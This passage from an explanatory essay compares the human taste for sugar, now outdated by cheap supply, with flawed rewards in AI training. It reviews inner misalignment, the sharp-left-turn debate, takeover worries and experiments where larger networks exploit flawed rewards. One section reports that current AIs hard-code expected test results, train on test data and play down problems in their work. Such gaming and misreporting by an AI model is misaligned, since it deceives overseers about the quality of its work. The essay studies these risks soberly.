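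Zhu and Zhang now describe their findings as effects of the rationing regime, not of a measured dose of sugar, and concede that they cannot fully separate sugar from calories. *Dietary sugar exposure in early life* provides some evidence against a role for other rationed foods, at least in mental health. People conceived after sugar rationing ended but while other rationing continued did no better than people conceived after all rationing had ended.

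The range of benefits is a reason for caution. One cause may well affect diabetes, stroke, dementia, anxiety and five cancers, but so may other differences between people born a few years apart. The evidence for diabetes is easier to accept than the evidence for anxiety because sugar is more directly linked to diabetes. But even the diabetes studies concern the effect of sugar on babies and unborn children, who did not choose how much to eat.

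### Health is not the number of descendants

Most people would count a diet that damages health as a failure, but natural selection may hardly act against it, because illness late in life may have little effect on how many descendants people leave. The people in the rationing studies were about 50 to 59 when they joined UK Biobank, and Zheng and colleagues excluded anyone who already had cardiovascular disease. Nearly all the heart attacks and strokes they counted therefore happened after people had finished having children. Such diseases could still have some effect on the number of descendants, since healthy grandparents may help grandchildren survive, but it is probably much smaller than the effect of illness at younger ages.

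Obesity in younger people can reduce fertility, so cheap sugar probably has some effect on family size. The trials and the rationing studies measured weight and disease, not family size. The world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to over eight billion while sugar became cheap nearly everywhere, but medicine and more reliable food supplies could easily hide any harm from sugar. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries, though for many reasons unrelated to sugar.

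The old weight on sugar would be failing by natural selection's standard if people with the usual liking for sugar now left fewer descendants than otherwise similar people with a weaker liking in the same modern surroundings. None of the evidence here compares these two groups, so it shows a loss of health but leaves open whether there is any loss in descendants.

### Which ability grew

This case also differs from the worm world and the corridor because the capability that grew belonged to whole societies, which became better at growing, refining and shipping sugar. People today don't plan much further ahead than people did in 1700. Individuals could overeat without having that capability themselves, and the farmers and refiners who built it up were mostly trying to earn a living. The taste for sugar, an individual reward shared by millions of buyers, helped to direct this collective capability.

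Greater access to sugar is not enough to cause harm. Honeyguides greatly increase the Hadza's access to honey, and *Dietary Transitions and Health Outcomes in Four Populations* puts honey at 15% of the calories in their traditional diet. That exceeds the World Health Organization's limit on sugar, which includes the sugar in honey. Yet obesity and diabetes are still rare among the Hadza, who get plenty of exercise, partly to reach the honey, and eat little ultra-processed food. A strong liking for sweetness seems to be safe at their level of power and in their surroundings.

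People's information has also improved, since anyone can now look up what sugar does to the body. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, better information does not stop an agent from overeating if its liking for food stays the same. This is consistent with Dicken and colleagues' finding that fewer than one in a thousand British adults follows all the official advice on healthy eating, though price, habit and lack of time could explain it equally well. Samuelson and Swinkels themselves attribute overeating mainly to changed surroundings, since putting on 20 pounds before winter made sense when starvation was a real risk.

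### Sweeteners, taxes and appetite drugs

People can also use the same collective power to create remedies, such as rationing. Rationing kept sugar consumption near today's recommended level for years, but adults' consumption rose again almost as soon as it ended.

Taxes can reverse part of the fall in sugar's price. Britain has taxed makers of sugary soft drinks since 2018, at a rate that depends on sugar content, and manufacturers cut the average sugar in the affected drinks by nearly half between 2015 and 2020. Obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was later about 8% lower than expected from earlier trends, but obesity among boys did not clearly change. The tax covers only drinks, so people can still buy plenty of other sweet food.

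Artificial sweeteners provide the taste without the calories, so the agent can get its reward with less harm to its health. In short trials, people who used them typically lost less than a kilogram more than people who did not. Over many years, however, users tend to be heavier, possibly because people who are gaining weight switch to sweeteners. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using them to control weight.

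Appetite drugs come closest to retuning the reward itself. Semaglutide makes people less hungry and food less tempting by imitating a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. In STEP 1, a trial of 1,961 overweight or obese adults published in 2021, people who took it for 68 weeks lost an average of 14.9% of their body weight, compared with 2.4% for those on a placebo. People on the highest dose of tirzepatide, a newer drug, lost about 21% in a similar trial. These effects are many times larger than the difference between Dicken and colleagues' two diets, though the drug trials lasted much longer.

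The drugs work only while people take them. A year after treatment stopped, the STEP 1 participants whom researchers were still following had regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost. The drugs may also be reducing obesity across whole populations. In Gallup's surveys, the share of American adults who were obese fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, as the number taking such drugs rose quickly. It isn't clear from the surveys how much of the fall was due to the drugs. Many people who might benefit from them still cannot afford them.

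## What human evolution can and cannot show about AI training

Some writers treat the taste for sugar as a warning about AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. In ancestral conditions, people with drives such as hunger and sexual desire left more descendants, so those drives spread.
2. Human abilities then grew much faster than selection could change the drives.
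3. People began to satisfy their drives in ways that leave no descendants, for example by having sex with contraception.
4. AI training also selects for results. It could therefore produce a system with drives that lead to good results only while its abilities are limited.

In this argument, growing capability mainly means more power over the environment, whereas in the experiments later in this section it mostly means a larger neural network.

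Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the strongest recent version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. They also imagine an AI trained on signs of human approval that later becomes powerful enough to drug people into expressing happiness. They conclude that developers will almost certainly fail to give an AI drives that stay compatible with human well-being outside training. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large after a "technological upgrade".

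Humans are a single case, so at best their history shows that drives can stop producing the results they were selected for, not that this usually happens. To justify "almost certainly", Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that developers understand too little about the inside of a modern AI to find and correct its unintended drives.

### Inner misalignment

The usual name for this problem, inner misalignment, comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or actions for those that score highly by a goal represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that score well by a measure the programmers chose, called the base objective. It may occasionally find a network that is also an optimiser,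 with its own goal, called the mesa-objective. Inner misalignment is a difference between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A difference between the base objective and what the programmers want is a separate problem, called outer misalignment.

In one hypothetical example, an agent learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors. *IABIED Book Review* describes a real case from 2022. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and rarely picked it up.

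In both examples the surroundings changed but the agent's abilities did not, so neither shows whether growing capability is a problem. Hubinger and colleagues have another example that does, in which a cleaning robot wants to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it collects ceases to exist. The robot cleans well because of this mistake, and would stop if it had a more accurate model of the world. They call this suboptimality alignment. The robot's goal suits its limited understanding, much as the recency bonus in the worm world suited a bird that could not see far ahead.

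The connection with the optimal reward problem is closer than it may seem. If $\theta$ stands for the network's settings and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy it follows, Hubinger and colleagues write

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

As in the optimal reward problem, the agent pursues one goal and is evaluated on another, but here no designer chose the goal it pursues. The equation assumes that the network finds the best policy for its own goal. Without that assumption, the goal that scores best in training depends on the network's limits, just as $R^*(c)$ depends on $c$.

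Hubinger and colleagues also explain why selection might favour substitute goals. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need to make that calculation. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar point with their model of food. But Hubinger and colleagues do not base their argument on evolution, and they expect the analogy to fail under close scrutiny.

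### A lifetime of learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the analogy between human evolution and AI training fails at its most important point. Selection acts on genes, which set up the brain's reward circuits and its way of learning. The brain then learns on its own for a lifetime. If it makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Selection cannot intervene when someone picks up a habit that will leave them with fewer descendants. Developers, by contrast, adjust an AI's settings directly throughout training.

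Pope also objects to treating the ancestral world as training and the modern world as a test. People alive today did all their learning in the modern world. Someone who loves doughnuts, for example, has eaten them and found them rewarding. Ancestral and modern people are therefore like two separate training runs in different environments, whereas the CoinRun agent trained on one set of levels and then failed on another.

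This objection seems right about inner misalignment, but it makes the human case a better example of an outdated reward. In Pope's account, genes set a reward, a separate learner pursues it, and the learner's abilities grow while the reward stays much the same. The agents in the worm world and the fishing grid work the same way. The comparison therefore applies to developers who set a reward once and leave a system to learn from it as its abilities grow.

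Pope thinks no sensible developer would repeat what evolution did, which would mean giving the inner learner billions of times more optimisation than the outer process and a reward that doesn't account for human goals, then never intervening. Milder versions are easier to imagine, such as an AI that keeps gathering and refining its own training data. Pope considers this riskier than AI helping with ordinary AI research, because the feedback could move the system away from human values, but still expects the risk to be manageable.

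Defenders of the analogy can answer that it depends on a much weaker claim than Pope supposes, that selecting for results does not determine which drives produce them. The CoinRun experiment supports that claim with an ordinary training run and no second level of learning. But if the analogy needs only that claim, the CoinRun experiment is the real evidence, and human evolution adds little.

### Was fitness ever the goal?

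Some critics reply that natural selection never had a goal, so people cannot have strayed from it. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured traits keep changing. Dark peppered moths spread when soot blackened English trees, because birds caught more of the pale ones, and pale moths spread again when the air became cleaner.

Selection can even reduce the average number of offspring. A bush that grows a trunk can take light and water from its neighbours. Once every plant has a trunk, they all put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit.

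On this view, people still want children and the other things selection led their ancestors to want, and modern life has only changed how they weigh these against each other. If so, an AI trained consistently towards one aim might pursue it more reliably than people have pursued any of theirs.

The argument can hold without the claim that selection has goals. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with Jacob Cannell, the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre drops that claim and defends a narrower one, "selection-misalignment". This occurs when a process selects strongly for X but produces a planner that pursues Y, which accompanied X only under the conditions of selection. The narrower claim is enough for the optimal reward problem, which requires a standard for comparing results but not a designer with goals.

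Most people still care about having children, which is harder to dismiss. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* replies that parents would probably still love children who gave up their genomes, so loving children is different from spreading genes. The essay predicts that the two will differ more as people's lives become less like those of their ancestors, because similar goals tend to differ most in extreme conditions. Today's families are only weak evidence for that prediction.

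### Eight billion people

Cannell argues that humans are among evolution's great successes. He estimates that humanity's fitness score is more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. Humans achieved this by reshaping the world in pursuit of their own drives, so, he reasons, those drives cannot have diverged far from fitness. Many individuals leave no descendants, but that is true of most species.

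TekhneMakre compares how many descendants people have with how many they could have if they tried. Few men are keen to donate sperm, although donors can have many more descendants. Couples who could easily raise another child use contraception. Technology makes people more powerful whatever their aims, so a growing population is weak evidence of what those aims are.

Both can be right, because they make different comparisons. Suppose that ancestral people scored 10 on fitness, that modern people with the same drives score 1,000, and that equally capable people who wanted only descendants would score 5,000. Modern people would then be a hundred times as fit as their ancestors but only a fifth as fit as they could be. To judge whether a reward is out of date, a designer needs TekhneMakre's comparison with an equally capable agent. Nobody can observe people who want only descendants, so the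 size of the loss is a guess.

Cannell's comparison is more relevant to whether an outdated reward leads to disaster. It is less reassuring if one AI suddenly gains control of the world, because individual oddities average out in a large population. Cannell estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the world would still have done reasonably well by the standard of fitness if a single medieval person had taken over by magic. He thinks such a takeover by an AI is unlikely.

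### Breeding instead of natural selection

Animal breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection, since breeders choose the traits they want. Dogs are friendly partly because people kept the friendly ones. AI developers can also observe a system in thousands of artificial situations, including ones meant to provoke bad behaviour, and adjust it when something goes wrong. To a limited extent, they can examine what happens inside it.

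Nobody can safely test how an AI system would behave if it had far more power than people. Developers can only withhold that power or simulate it, and a capable system may notice the simulation. Dog breeders never faced this problem, because dogs were not going to become more powerful than their owners. The comparison with dog breeding therefore supports optimism about gradual improvements that developers can check as they go, but much less optimism about a sudden jump in capability.

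### Do trained agents pursue reward?

All the arguments so far assume that a trained system pursues something like a goal. A different criticism concerns reward itself. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest ways to train a policy directly, each action changes the network's settings as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $G$ is the total reward after the action and $\eta$ sets the step size. A total of 10 changes the settings ten times as much as a total of 1, and a total of 0 changes nothing. The reward controls how strongly training reinforces what the agent has just done. The agent need not represent or want the reward, and training cannot reinforce an action the agent has never tried. Critics who make this point add that people do not simply want their brains' reward signals either. They recommend studying how those signals shape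 a person's values over a lifetime, a process that resembles AI training more than evolution does.

How much this criticism matters depends on the agent. The bird in the worm world adds up future rewards whenever it plans, and a Q-learning agent estimates them, so both are built to pursue reward. Language models are usually trained with relatives of REINFORCE, and the criticism applies to them. Even so, a fixed reward can cause problems without the model pursuing reward. If training continues while the model's abilities grow, the model will sometimes find by chance a new way to earn reward, and training will then make that behavior more common. Models rewarded for their own confidence could come to pad their answers with repeated text in this way, without aiming to be confident.

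Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their programs, training on test data and playing down problems in their work. Redwood Research argues that this behaviour increasingly resembles a motive to do well in training and evaluation, although still a somewhat incoherent one. The critics' account also fits these examples, because training may have reinforced only particular tricks. Better evidence for a motive would be a model that actively looks for ways to score well that training never rewarded. Redwood Research expects developers to notice this behaviour in AIs that have such motives.

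### Experiments with flawed rewards

Researchers can vary the abilities of machines, but they cannot vary those of past humans. Pan and colleagues kept each of nine flawed rewards fixed while training networks of different sizes. The largest network was between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the task.

In the traffic task, the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic task, modelled on Austin, Texas, it can raise, lower or maintain the level of restrictions each day. In a third task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes every five minutes. The last task is the game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river.

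| Task | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | average speed instead of journey time | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | too little weight on health | no |
| Epidemic | political cost left out | yes, abruptly |
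| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no |
| Riverraid | a penalty for shooting | no |
| Insulin | health risk instead of cost | yes, gradually |

The reward for average speed, which led large networks to keep a car waiting on the ramp, was the only flawed reward that correlated negatively with the true reward in the four environments Pan and colleagues checked. The other flawed rewards correlated positively with the true reward even where the flaw did harm, and the correlation was higher early in training than later. A designer who checked only networks early in training could easily have concluded that a flawed reward was fine.

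Two of the five failures are open to dispute, because whether the agents failed depends on which drawbacks the designer includes in the objective. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both the use of intensive care and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also penalizes the unpopularity of restricting people before many are visibly ill. In the insulin task, larger networks protected the patient better but used more insulin. At Pan and colleagues' prices, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment was still more expensive overall, but many patients would prefer it.

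Other kinds of capability did not always have the same effect as size. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm when the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. Longer training with a similar reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, more precise control of the cars lowered the true reward while the flawed reward stayed about the same. More testing for infection had a similar but smaller effect in the epidemic. In these two cases the agents did not clearly earn more of the flawed reward, so a strong pull towards the flaw probably does not explain the result. They may have moved between policies that earned about the same flawed reward.

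The abrupt drops worry Pan and colleagues because they were hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. The researchers tried to detect the change by comparing a new agent's choices with those of a small agent that people had already checked. Each detector failed in at least one case, scoring below 60% when guessing would score 50%.

### Flawed rewards and language models

Pan and colleagues' networks each learned one narrow task, and results from language models vary more. More steps made the problem worse in *SpecBench*, but a larger model made no difference in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. With confidence rewards, longer training usually made things worse, while better knowledge of the subject delayed the decline. More search and more training therefore seem more dangerous than size alone, though these studies used different tasks and rewards.

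Redwood Research speculates that greater capability may also make a flawed reward easier to repair. In its account, a model that deliberately seeks reward would need only a few examples to adapt to a corrected one, because it would mainly have to learn what now earns reward. A description of the new reward might even be enough if the model trusts its developers. But the model would still pursue whatever the developers can check, so its work could remain poor in areas such as safety research, where quality is hard to judge.

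### How a flawed reward differs from a helpful bonus

Any flawed reward $P$ is the objective plus a bonus, because the designer can always write

$$P = R_O + (P - R_O)$$

The earlier condition for harm therefore applies to both, with the term in brackets as the bonus.

A weak agent does better with a bonus tuned for it than with the plain objective, which may not be true of a flawed reward. Pan and colleagues say a designer may use a substitute because it is easier to measure than the objective or because it is easier to optimise. A substitute that is easier to optimise helps a weak learner in the same way as a bonus, and the designer can drop it once the learner is strong enough. The designer may be unable to drop a substitute chosen because it is easier to measure. For example, a video site that rewards clicks because it cannot measure its users' well-being still cannot measure it after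 the learner improves, so it has no objective to switch to.

The taste for sweetness resembles a tuned bonus in this respect, since it probably helped people who could not judge food well. It is less clear whether the traffic reward does. Average speed gives feedback at every moment, which might help a small network learn, but Pan and colleagues compared only agents trained on flawed rewards. One test would be to train small and large networks on average speed and on journey time. If speed works as a bonus for weak learners, training on it should give shorter journeys than training on journey time in small networks, but longer ones in large networks.
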